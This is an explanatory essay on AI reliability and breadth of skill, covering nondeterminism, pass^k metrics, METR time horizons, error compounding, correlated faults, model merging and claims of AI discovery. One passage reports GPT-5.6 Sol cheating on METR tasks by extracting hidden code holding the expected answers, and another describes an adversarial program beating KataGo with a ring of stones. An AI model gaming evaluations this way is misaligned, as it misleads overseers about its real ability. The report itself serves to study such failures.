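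Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). He gave an open model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at zero temperature and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". When he rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on how busy the server was, all 1,000 responses were identical, but they took longer to generate.

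The quality of a model's answers also depends on the systems that run it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that made its Claude models perform worse for several weeks, even though their weights had not changed. In the worst hour, one fault sent 16 per cent of requests for one model to wrongly configured servers.

Users rarely type the same thing twice, so exact repetition matters less than it seems. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released over 24 months on two sets of agent tasks, one in customer service and one in general research. They ran every task five times, reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, and deliberately made tools fail. Most models still performed well when tools failed, but many did noticeably worse with the reworded instructions.

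Rabanser and colleagues score a model's consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and average the scores across tasks. A task the model completes in every run scores 1, while one it completes in four runs out of five scores only 0.36. Consistency was low for all the models, and small models often equalled or beat large ones. Overall reliability, which also covers robustness and how well a model's confidence predicts its success, improved only slightly over the 24 months.

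A task that a model fails every time gets a consistency score of 1, the same as a task it solves every time. A model that goes from never solving a task to solving it four times out of five therefore becomes less consistent by this measure, even though it has improved. Some of the small models' consistency may come from failing the same tasks every time. Rabanser and colleagues separate reliability from ability so that progress on one cannot hide a lack of progress on the other. But someone deciding whether a system is good enough to use needs a measure that combines them.

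### Eight successes in a row

The usual combined measure, written pass^k, is the chance that k attempts at the same task all succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, this is pᵏ, so a system with a 90 per cent success rate would succeed eight times in a row only 43 per cent of the time (0.9⁸). Coverage, which counts a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds, rises with more attempts, while pass^k falls. Coverage suits a mathematician who needs one valid proof, while pass^k suits a shop whose refund software needs to work for every customer.

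*ReliabilityBench* (2026) warns that real agents often depart from the simple formula. In τ-bench (2024), the test that made pass^k popular, Yao and colleagues had models act as customer service agents for an imaginary shop. GPT-4o completed about 61 per cent of the tasks on a single attempt. If every task had been equally hard and the attempts independent, it would have succeeded in all eight attempts on only 2 per cent of tasks. The actual figure was just under 25 per cent. That is still poor, but it is twelve times the formula's prediction because the model could do some tasks almost every time and others almost never.

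METR, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, found the same pattern in longer tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of software tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on each task in the mixed group, its overall success rate would be 50 per cent. It would then succeed eight times in a row on about 33 per cent of the tasks, compared with 0.4 per cent for a system with a 50 per cent chance on every task.

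*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent solves consistently, inconsistently and never. Trying again helps only with the inconsistent ones. A user who knew which group each task belonged to could get perfect results from GPT-5 on a third of the tasks.

Agents' own confidence ratings are not yet a very good guide to which group a task is in. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing a task. The average rating was closer to the true success rate in recent models than in older ones. But on general research tasks, recent models' ratings were no better at separating successes from failures, and in some of the newest models they were worse.

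Current systems are still far from repeating their best performance on everyday work. ShellBench, a test from late 2026, gives agents tasks involving emails, calendars, receipts and phishing attempts, and runs each task three times under identical conditions. According to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed all three runs in fewer than half of cases. Agents also failed to account for a school pickup in 79.5 per cent of cases.

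### What does one error in a hundred steps cost?

Repetition also happens inside a single task. If a job has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and any failed step makes the whole job fail, then the job succeeds with probability pⁿ. Raising the accuracy of each step from 99 to 99.9 per cent therefore raises the success rate of a 100-step job from about 37 to 90 per cent.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the longest job that a system can finish with a chosen probability s:

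H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For an even chance of success, H is 69 steps at 99 per cent accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9 per cent. Cutting errors tenfold lets a system complete a task about ten times longer, though it raises the score on a test of single steps by less than one percentage point. This is the illusion the title refers to, since progress that seems to be slowing on short tests can still rapidly increase the length of task a system can complete.

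The value of consistency depends on the task. In a simple model on the technology policy blog Freedom to Tinker, each decision has one value if it is right and a lower one if it is wrong. If the machine's error rate keeps falling exponentially, most of the benefit arrives soon after the machine overtakes people. For example, if its error rate halves every year, it captures seven-eighths of the possible improvement over people within three years of matching them. This model is reasonable for sorting photographs but wrong for long chains of work, where cutting the error rate at each step from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent can turn a system that usually fails into one that usually succeeds.

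The formula assumes that every step is equally risky and that nobody can correct a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested how well the formula describes language models by making the steps trivial. They gave a model a dictionary that matched common five-letter words to numbers. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning.

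Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But even the best of the main group, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of making no mistakes over 15 turns when the models answered without writing out any reasoning. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, which the formula does not allow for. People usually get better at a repetitive task with practice, at least until they tire.

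One cause was the length of the conversation, since models lose accuracy in long texts. To look for another, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the model made. Language models learn to continue text plausibly, so when the text is full of mistakes, they tend to add more. Larger models were just as susceptible, even those that handled length alone well.

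Models that reason before answering did not have this problem. At turn 100, the accuracy of Qwen3's reasoning versions stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Removing the old answers from the conversation also helped models that did not reason. This resembles Sotala's idea of going back to a rested copy. A model does not tire, but the record of a long job can make it perform worse. A fresh context window restores its performance, as long as somebody passes on the information it still needs.

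Sinha and colleagues also measured how many steps a reasoning model could carry out in a single turn with at least 80 per cent accuracy. The figure was 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under the formula, GPT-5's result implies about one error in 10,000 steps, which few people could match when adding up numbers. But the task is artificial, and a model can add the numbers in groups instead of one at a time. Sinha and colleagues say success on it is necessary but not sufficient for long practical work, where the right next step is often unclear.

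Long reasoning can also make a model's errors less consistent. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele et al., 2026) splits models' errors into bias and variance, much as Kahneman and his co-authors split people's errors into bias and noise. The longer the models spent reasoning or acting, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This pattern also appeared when a model happened to think for longer than usual about the same question, so it isn't only because harder questions take longer. Since the finding is about variance's share of the error and not the total, a model can make fewer mistakes overall while those that remain become harder to predict.

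### When can a system recover from its mistakes?

A system is much more likely to complete a long task correctly if something catches its errors along the way. Suppose it makes a mistake in 1 per cent of steps, and a check after each step catches and repairs nine mistakes in ten. Only 0.1 per cent of steps then leave an error behind, so the chance of finishing 100 steps correctly rises from 37 to 90 per cent, even though the system itself makes mistakes just as often as before.

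*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) took this to an extreme with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs from one peg to another. With 20 discs, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves, so a system that was 99.9 per cent accurate per move would have essentially no chance of finishing. The researchers gave each move to fresh copies of a small model, discarded answers that looked faulty, and kept asking until one answer had a large enough lead in votes. They finished without an error. The task was an ideal case because they could divide the work into tiny identical steps and tell each copy the strategy in advance.

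An agent can recover from a mistake only if someone or something can notice it and it can be undone. A coding agent can run the tests, see that one fails and change the code back. An agent that has paid the wrong supplier may not find out for a month, and may not get the money back.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced METR's time horizon, attributes recent progress on long tasks mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. But METR's tasks are unusually forgiving. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that software scores them automatically, no other agents take part, and very few carry a severe penalty for a mistake. Systems may therefore recover from mistakes less often in ordinary work than in METR's tests.

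### How much shorter are the tasks a machine can do reliably?

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR records how long skilled people take to complete more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success at each task length. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50 per cent, and the 80 per cent horizon is the length at which it is 80 per cent.

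The gap between the 50 per cent and 80 per cent horizons is large. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that, on METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes. In 2026, METR put the 50 per cent horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and its 80 per cent horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay critical of such forecasts, gives that 80 per cent horizon as 4 hours.

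Some of this gap would exist for any system that makes occasional mistakes. If a model has the same chance of failing in every minute of work, the formula for H gives a 50 per cent horizon about 3.1 times as long as its 80 per cent horizon (ln(0.5)/ln(0.8)). For Claude Opus 4.5 the ratio was almost 11, and for Mythos Preview it was at least 4. Length is therefore only part of what makes a task hard. These models failed some fairly short tasks and succeeded at some very long ones.

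People who need more than 80 per cent reliability have very little evidence to rely on. METR's curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length. Extending the curve through the two figures for Claude Opus 4.5 gives a 90 per cent horizon of about 7 minutes and a 99 per cent horizon of about 7 seconds. The 99 per cent figure is unreliable because a few badly designed short tasks could change it completely. METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon for this reason, though it expects one to grow at about the same rate as the others.

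A 16-hour horizon at a 50 per cent standard does not mean that an employer can hand over 16-hour jobs and expect them to be completed. *Misplaced panic over AI progress* is right about this, but it goes too far in saying that a graph with that standard "does not address reliable performance. At all." A system needs some reliability to finish a day-long task even half the time.

The measurements have also become less precise as models have improved, because METR has run short of tasks that are too hard for them:

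- METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50 per cent horizon at 12 hours, but Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours.
- GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) put its horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those attempts are left out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. It does not regard any of the three as robust.
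- METR considers all measurements above 16 hours on this set of tasks unreliable.

METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), covers newer models and uses a set of tasks that includes much longer ones. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, METR found that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Models still did worse than people on work that calls for judgement and has no answer to check against.

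Figures from inside AI companies are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed its researchers' real tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs models for users.

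If failures came at a constant rate, doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, so a success rate of 46 per cent on the shorter tasks would fall to about 21 per cent on the longer ones. The actual rate was 35 per cent, which is another sign that the kind of task matters as well as its length.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such figures to estimate how short a real task must be for agents to succeed 80 per cent of the time. Its estimates are about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, with OpenAI's figure adjusted for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Comparing these estimates with METR's horizons somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the two measure time differently. METR times skilled people who are new to the problem, while an expert who already knows the project may finish up to ten times sooner. Even a tenfold correction would raise the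 estimates only to about one and a half to three hours. On this evidence, machines are far from doing a day's work at their best level every time.

### What happens when every copy has the same fault?

Identical copies of a model can also all make the same mistake. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each see one patient with the same unusual scan. If each hospital has its own doctor, and each doctor independently has a 5 per cent chance of misreading it, about 50 patients get the wrong diagnosis. If all the hospitals use copies of one model, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the model misreads scans of this kind, the expected number of wrong diagnoses is still 50, but there is a 95 per cent chance that every patient gets the right diagnosis and a 5 per cent chance that all 1,000 get the wrong one.

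A second opinion also loses its value when it comes from a copy of the same model, because the copy would repeat the first one's mistake. Two independent doctors would both misread the scan only 0.25 per cent of the time, so when one was wrong, the other would usually disagree and alert them to the error. Running the same model again does not help either. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave 13 agents three attempts at each of a set of analytical tasks. On the tasks labelled "divert", 11 of the 13 failed to get any task completely right all three times, and the same failures tended to recur.

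Very strong systems can have such faults too. KataGo is a program that plays Go far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program to look for its weaknesses. Amateurs could beat this second program, but it won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo by building a ring of stones that KataGo failed to recognise as a threat. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the trick and won 14 games out of 15 without a computer's help. A human champion might lose to it once, but would then learn from the defeat. KataGo's weights stayed the same after every loss, so anyone who knew the trick could use it against any copy.

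Uniformity makes faults easier to repair as well. A developer who finds a mistake in one copy has found it in every copy, and can replace them all with a corrected version. Retraining 1,000 doctors would take much longer, and some would keep making the mistake. Safety tests are also more informative, because the results for one copy apply to every copy that runs in the same way.

How much this helps depends on whether developers find the faults before someone exploits them. KataGo's developers later trained it to resist the ring attack. Researchers then trained a new attacker, which won 91 per cent of its games against the improved version.

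## What follows when one system holds the skills of many people?

No one person has the combined skills of many experts, because getting good at even one hard task takes years. Training a model is slow too, but every copy of the trained model has everything it learned. One machine might therefore combine skills that no person has time to learn together. How useful this is depends on how much people lose by specialising and whether the machine can use its skills together.

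In *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* (2008), the economist Benjamin Jones argues that progress forces people to specialise. Each generation has to learn what earlier ones discovered before it can add to it. As knowledge grows, inventors can either study for longer, which leaves fewer years for inventing, or learn a narrower field and rely on colleagues for the rest. For example, the microprocessor began with Ted Hoff, who developed the design with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn it into a working chip. Federico Faggin knew how, and he may have been the only person in the world who could do it.

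Jones tested the idea on 2.1 million American patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, with increases in all 36 fields of technology he examined. Solo inventors became about 6 per cent less likely each decade to change fields between one patent and the next. Among about 56,000 inventors whose ages he found in public records, the average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years a decade. The ages are his weakest evidence because the inventors he could trace were not a random sample.

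Jones found a similar pattern when he compared patents from the same period. He counted the patents that each patent cited, the patents that those cited, and so on, and took a larger total as a sign of deeper knowledge. Patents with larger totals had larger teams, and their solo inventors changed fields less often. Cheaper travel and communication could also have made teams larger over time, but that does not explain differences between patents from the same period.

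Inventors in deep fields were hardly any older, though. In 31 of the 36 fields, the average age at first patent was about 29. Jones's explanation is that few people will study for longer to enter a field that pays no better, so they learn a smaller part of it instead. In his model, the cost of an education is

E = (b × D)^ε

where D is the depth of knowledge in the field, b is the breadth that the person learns and ε is a positive constant. If people in every field accept the same cost, b × D has to be the same everywhere, so someone who enters a field twice as deep learns half as much of its breadth.

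A machine can avoid much of this burden. A person who studies both law and chemistry has only one career in which to use that training, while a developer can train a model in both once and then run as many copies as the hardware allows.

### Fish oil and cold fingers

Specialisation can also lead researchers to miss discoveries. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* explains that each specialist sees only part of the scientific literature. As a result, nobody may notice that a fact in one field answers a question in another.

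The standard example comes from Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago. In 1986 he proposed a treatment for Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood vessels in the fingers narrow too much in the cold. *EpiphaNet*, which describes a later tool for finding such links, sets out how he got there:

1. He searched for articles on Raynaud's and found a few reports that patients' blood was unusually thick and their red blood cells unusually stiff.
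2. He searched the literature on those properties of blood for articles whose titles did not mention Raynaud's.
3. Some of them reported that fish oil made blood thinner and red cells more flexible.

Swanson put together two sets of articles whose writers took no notice of each other, and concluded that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. According to his 1989 paper, *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, nobody had proposed this before. He had no medical result of his own.

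A trial soon gave the idea some support. DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah (1989), in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*, gave 32 patients capsules of either fish oil or olive oil and then cooled their hands. After six weeks, the typical patient on fish oil lasted 46.5 minutes before an attack, up from 31.3. Only patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease benefited. In five of 11 such patients on fish oil, the researchers could no longer bring on an attack at one of the later visits, compared with one of nine on olive oil. This is encouraging but far from conclusive, because if fish oil did nothing, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in its favour about 12 per cent of the time.

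Choosing the right link, as Swanson did, is hard even for a machine that has read everything and can list every possible link. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes a program that ranked possible links to Raynaud's by how many intermediate topics they shared. Fish oil came 1,025th, and 1,512th under a more sophisticated statistical measure. *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* reports better results from a classifier trained to discard unhelpful intermediate topics. The classifier and a filter on the type of topic together moved fish oil from 128th to 45th, using only articles from before Swanson's discovery.

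Even with fish oil in 45th place, a researcher working down the list would examine 44 other ideas first. Some of those might also be good, so the low rank doesn't prove the list was bad. But a trial like this one takes months, while reading an article takes minutes. A machine with knowledge from every field has an advantage over specialists only if it can identify which of the many possible connections are worth testing.

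### Can an imitator beat the people it imitates?

A common objection is that a language model cannot exceed people because it learns by imitating them. Its initial training rewards it for predicting what a person wrote, even if the person was wrong, and doesn't reward it for writing something better.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, reply that a model learns from almost all available writing rather than imitating one person, so it can plan with more knowledge than anyone has. It can also use tools, search through many possibilities and act quickly. Millions of copies could exchange information far faster than people can talk. Bengio and colleagues think running many copies might by itself take an imitative system past human abilities.

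This is a good answer to anyone who hopes that imitation will keep AI safely at the human level, though much of it concerns what surrounds the model. A system with more knowledge, speed and copies could outdo people even if each of its judgements were only as good as a person's. Whether its judgements can be better is a separate question that researchers can test.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with chess by training small language models on game records from the website Lichess. The records gave only the moves and results, without a board or the rules. One model was trained on games by players rated up to 1000, another on players up to 1300 and a third on players up to 1500. The first two models reached ratings of about 1500, well above any player in their training data.

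This happened only at a very low temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses. At a temperature of 1, an ideal imitator plays each move as often as the players did. If there are k players, and player i scores Rᵢ on average, its own score is

R = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) / k

which cannot exceed the best player's score. At a temperature near zero, the model always plays the most popular move, so it in effect takes a majority vote. Weak players often play sensibly until they make one terrible move. When they make different terrible moves in the same position, none of those moves wins the vote. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the improvement came from relatively few positions, as this explanation predicts.

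The model that learned from players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that the difference between 1500 and 2000 players is more than random mistakes. Stronger players also chose more similar moves, which left less for voting to correct. Voting can't supply an idea that none of the players had, and the researchers state that their results are not evidence of new reasoning.

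*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a model can outperform the people it learns from. It can cancel out their random errors, as in chess, learn each subject from those who know it, or combine facts from different people to answer a question that none of them could.

A model can outscore each of the people it learns from, without taking a vote among them, if those who know a subject write most of what it reads about that subject. Suppose a lawyer is right about law 90 per cent of the time and about cryptography 30 per cent, while a cryptographer is the reverse. On a test split equally between the two subjects, each would score 60 per cent. If the lawyer writes 80 per cent of what the model reads about law, the cryptographer writes 80 per cent of what it reads about cryptography, and each writes the rest of the other's subject, a model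 that merely reproduces the mixture will be right 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78 per cent of the time on both. If those shares are reversed, it will be right only 42 per cent of the time.

Abreu and colleagues tested all three with invented facts that a model could not already know. They trained models on short texts written by simulated experts. When 100 experts each knew a random 20 per cent of the facts and made independent mistakes about the rest, the model got more than 80 per cent right. When experts specialised and wrote mainly about what they knew, the model could become almost perfect even though each expert knew just 1 per cent of the facts.

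Combining facts was much harder. A question might require one fact known only to the first expert and another known only to the second, just as Swanson's idea needed one fact about fish oil and another about Raynaud's. The model had learned almost all the separate facts, but it answered only 34 per cent of these questions correctly, compared with 20 per cent for a simple shortcut. Varying the wording of the training texts raised this to 37 per cent. Letting the model write out the intermediate fact before answering raised it to over 60 per cent, because it could then recall the two facts in turn instead of combining them in a single step.

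The models were small and the facts artificial, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The results still show that a model can hold two facts and fail to connect them, even when asked exactly the right question.

Yudkowsky argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. For example, someone can easily multiply two large prime numbers and publish the product followed by the primes. To predict the primes from the product, a model would have to factorise it, which may be far beyond the writer's ability. Training can therefore reward abilities that no writer had, but the model may not acquire them, since it can fail at the hardest predictions.

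The objection also matters less now that developers train models on the models' own successful attempts at problems with checkable answers, because no person needs to have found the answer first.

### How copies can exchange skills

People pass on skills slowly, through explanation and practice. In the excerpt that AI Impacts reproduces, Bostrom expects digital minds to do it by swapping files, but only if they share a common format for what they know, so not every pair of machines could exchange skills this easily.

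Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, regards this kind of sharing as a decisive advantage of digital intelligence. In talks since 2023 he has described thousands of copies that start with the same weights and read different texts. Each copy works out how its weights should change, and all of them then make the average change. If w stands for the weights, gᵢ for the change that copy i's text calls for and η for the size of the step, then

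w_new = w + (η/n)(g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)

After this step, the n copies are still identical, and each has learned a little from everything the others read. It is as if thousands of students took different courses and each learned the material from every course.

An update to a model with a trillion weights, at 16 bits each, contains 16 trillion bits. Coupé and colleagues (2019) estimated that speech conveys about 39 bits a second, in languages as different as English and Japanese. At that rate, reading out the update would take about 13,000 years. This comparison overstates the machines' advantage, because most of those bits are redundant. Lin and colleagues reported in *Deep Gradient Compression* (2018) that 99.9 per cent of what the copies exchanged in their experiments was unnecessary. Removing the same share here would cut the reading time to about 13 years.

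Hinton's account describes how developers train large models, not what copies usually do once customers are using them, because their weights then stay fixed.

Averaging copies is riskier if developers have trained them separately on different tasks. For example, two small networks might both work well, each with one unit that detects edges and another that detects colours, but in opposite positions. Averaging them would produce two units that each do half of both jobs, and may do neither properly. This is a simple version of Bostrom's problem with formats.

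Models that start from the same trained weights tend to keep compatible formats if their later training is fairly light. Ilharco and colleagues used this in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). They subtracted the original weights θ₀ from those of each specialised model θᵢ, and added the differences together:

θ_merged = θ₀ + λ[(θ₁ − θ₀) + (θ₂ − θ₀) + …]

where λ controls how strongly to apply them. When they merged eight image-recognition specialists in this way, the single resulting model kept about 91 per cent of the specialists' accuracy on average. That is impressive for simple addition, but an employer who needed the best possible performance on one task would still choose the specialist.

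Merging can also produce a combination of skills that none of the original models had. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024), Akiba and colleagues at Sakana AI combined a Japanese language model with two mathematics models. All three came from the same base model. On mathematics questions in Japanese, the original models scored about 10, 18 and 30 per cent, and the merged model scored 52. A program had to search many possible mixtures to find one that worked so well.

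Sotala imagined that digital minds might instead share self-contained skill modules. In the extreme case, a whole population could rely on a few modules and learn hardly anything individually. *LoRA* (Hu and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to make something like these modules, by training a small set of additional weights and leaving the model's original weights unchanged. For GPT-3, this reduced the file for a new skill from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. But the file works only with the model it was made for, and Sotala's condition that a skill be separable from the rest of the mind still applies.

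Distillation works between models with different formats because one model learns from another's answers, without needing its weights. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used its R1 model to produce most of a set of about 800,000 examples, then trained smaller models on the set. One of these, with 32 billion weights, scored 73 per cent on the AIME mathematics exam, against 80 per cent for R1. A model of the same size trained by trial and error, without R1's examples, scored only 47 per cent. Distillation therefore gave the smaller model most of R1's skill at much lower cost.

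Developers can pass skills between models in several ways, but each has a drawback. Averaging needs a common starting point, merging can weaken the original skills, and distillation takes a great many examples. None yet makes transferring skills between two unrelated models as easy as sharing files.

### Why had models found so few new connections?

In a 2023 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, why language models had not made discoveries by connecting pieces of the enormous share of human knowledge they had memorised. Patel thought a moderately intelligent person with that much knowledge would notice that two different things cause the same symptom and see that this pointed to a cure. Amodei guessed that the models had enough knowledge but were not yet skilled enough at combining it.

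The experiments of Abreu and colleagues are consistent with Amodei's guess. Another possibility is that the models never searched for connections. Swanson spent time doing so, while a chatbot answers the question it is given and stops. In *LLM Daydreaming* (2025), the essayist Gwern Branwen suggested fixing this with a program that repeatedly picks pairs of facts, prompts one model to look for an interesting link between them and has another model judge the result.

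This takes a lot of work because a million facts form about 500 billion pairs. If one pair in ten million leads to a valuable idea, a judge that accepts every valuable pair and one in a thousand of the others would leave researchers with 10,000 bad ideas for every good one. Only a better judge would improve that ratio, as with repeated attempts at a problem.

By 2025 the answer to Patel was beginning to change, though early claims of discovery often looked weaker on inspection. Google gave its "AI co-scientist" a question about how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Within two days the system proposed the answer that José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had reached after years of work but not yet published. *New Scientist* later reported that the system had worked from an earlier paper by the team, which contained a key part of the answer. Penadés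 said the system had put together parts of the answer that were already in print. If so, the result was less original than it first seemed, but it was still the kind of connection Patel had asked for.

In October that year, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of the problems, pointed out that he had listed these ten as open only because he did not know of the papers that had solved them. The announcement was wrong, because GPT-5 had found those papers rather than solved the problems itself. Swanson would probably still have seen value in the search, since the solutions had existed for years without Bloom knowing about them.

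The evidence from 2026 is stronger in mathematics. Nobody outside OpenAI has verified the full set of 722 manuscripts it released in October, but the solutions that came with computer-checked proofs are hard to dismiss. The claim that models with so much knowledge produce nothing new is no longer credible.

It is much less clear whether those results came from connecting distant fields. A model might prove a theorem by combining two subjects when no single mathematician knows both well, or by applying a familiar method more persistently than anyone else had. Only the first would show the benefit of many specialities in one system. Counting solved problems cannot distinguish the two, so mathematicians will have to read the proofs and judge where the ideas came from.

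Claims in biology are harder to assess. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to the *New York Times*, a research group in Copenhagen said it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Both statements can be true if Claude contributed a useful step to work that was already well advanced, but in that case the group deserves most of the credit for finding the system.

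A fair test would give the same model the same problem without the group's findings, to see whether its own knowledge was enough to identify the system or whether the discovery depended on what the researchers told it. Restricting a model to writing from before a discovery works on the same principle, and researchers have already done this for fish oil with programs that search the literature. A current language model couldn't be used for the fish oil test because its training data includes accounts of Swanson's work.

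AI results are weaker in open-ended research than in mathematics. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both papers the agents wrote. Another run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and people who have already answered a question may be hard to please.

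Patel's question therefore has a partial answer. Models have begun to find new results, most convincingly where a computer can check them. But there is little public evidence so far that their advantage comes from combining knowledge across fields, which is what Swanson's example would suggest.

### When one skill is missing

Some researchers doubt that one system should hold many skills. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a system with limited resources does better if it uses them on one kind of task. For example, they expect a dedicated protein-folding system to beat one that must also fold laundry. Training a model on several tasks can help when the tasks have something in common, but it can make the model worse when they compete for the same weights.

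Programming contests offer a partial counterexample. OpenAI prepared a version of its o1 model for them, using strategies designed by people, and estimated its rating at 2214. Its later o3 model reached 2724 without those strategies, which shows that a specialist's lead can disappear when general models improve. This doesn't refute Goldfeder and colleagues, since o3 was also a newer model with more training, and a specialised version of it might have done even better.

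Goldfeder and colleagues would allow several specialist models to work as parts of a larger system, provided that engineers design how they work together. For most purposes, this would be as good as one model with every skill. A language model that can run AlphaFold does not need to predict protein structures itself. However, the model must correctly determine when to use the tool, what input to give it and whether to trust the result.

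A system with many separate skills can still fail to combine them. Press and colleagues (2023) asked models questions that combined two facts. Larger models answered more of the single-fact questions correctly, but even when they got both facts right, they got the combined question wrong at least as often as smaller models did. Having models write out intermediate steps has since become standard practice and helps a great deal, but a model still has to identify which steps a problem needs.

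People also find it difficult to judge where a machine's skills end. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On business tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who used it finished 12 per cent more tasks, worked 25 per cent faster and produced better results. On a task that the researchers designed to be beyond GPT-4, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to answer correctly than those without it. Both kinds of task looked like ordinary consulting work. Current models are much more capable, but a stronger model whose skills are uneven can mislead people in the same way on harder tasks.

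One missing skill can stop a machine from taking over a job. Suppose a job has five parts that each take a fifth of a person's time, and a machine can do four of them almost instantly but cannot do the fifth. If the fifth part can be done separately, a person who does only that part can get through five times as much work, and an employer with a fixed amount of work needs only a fifth as many people.

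A machine that can do four of a job's five parts saves much less time when the fifth part depends on the others. An editor who has to decide whether a long report is sound may need to understand how someone gathered the evidence and why they left things out. If a machine did that work, the editor might have to repeat much of it before deciding. The editor's part would then take far more than a fifth of the time the whole job originally took.

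## Where is there little or no room above the best humans?

A system with every human skill would still do no better than people at some tasks. Shah and colleagues found no general reason for AI progress to stop at the human level, but particular tasks can have a ceiling close to it. These ceilings have different causes, which affect whether a machine that cannot do a task better could still have an advantage by doing it faster or more cheaply.

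### When the answer is already good enough

In noughts and crosses, anyone who learns a few rules can avoid losing, so even a superintelligent opponent could only draw. English draughts is much harder, but in 2007 the team behind the program Chinook proved that it also ends in a draw if neither player makes a mistake. Marion Tinsley, the human champion, lost fewer than ten games in four decades. A machine can play faster than Tinsley at almost no cost, but none could have outperformed him by as much as chess programs outperform the best chess players.

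For other tasks, a perfect answer is worth little more than an ordinary one. AI Impacts gives as examples choosing lunch, making a booking and writing down a phone number. If the best dish on a menu is worth £10 to a diner who usually picks one worth £9.80, perfect choice adds only 20p. AI Impacts points out that a machine could still do such tasks faster or more cheaply, and the financial gain often comes from that. A hotel that takes a thousand bookings a day could save most of the wages it pays for that work, even if the bookings were no better. Small improvements also add up, since 20p a meal is worth £200,000 to a caterer who serves a million meals.

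### When nobody can predict the outcome

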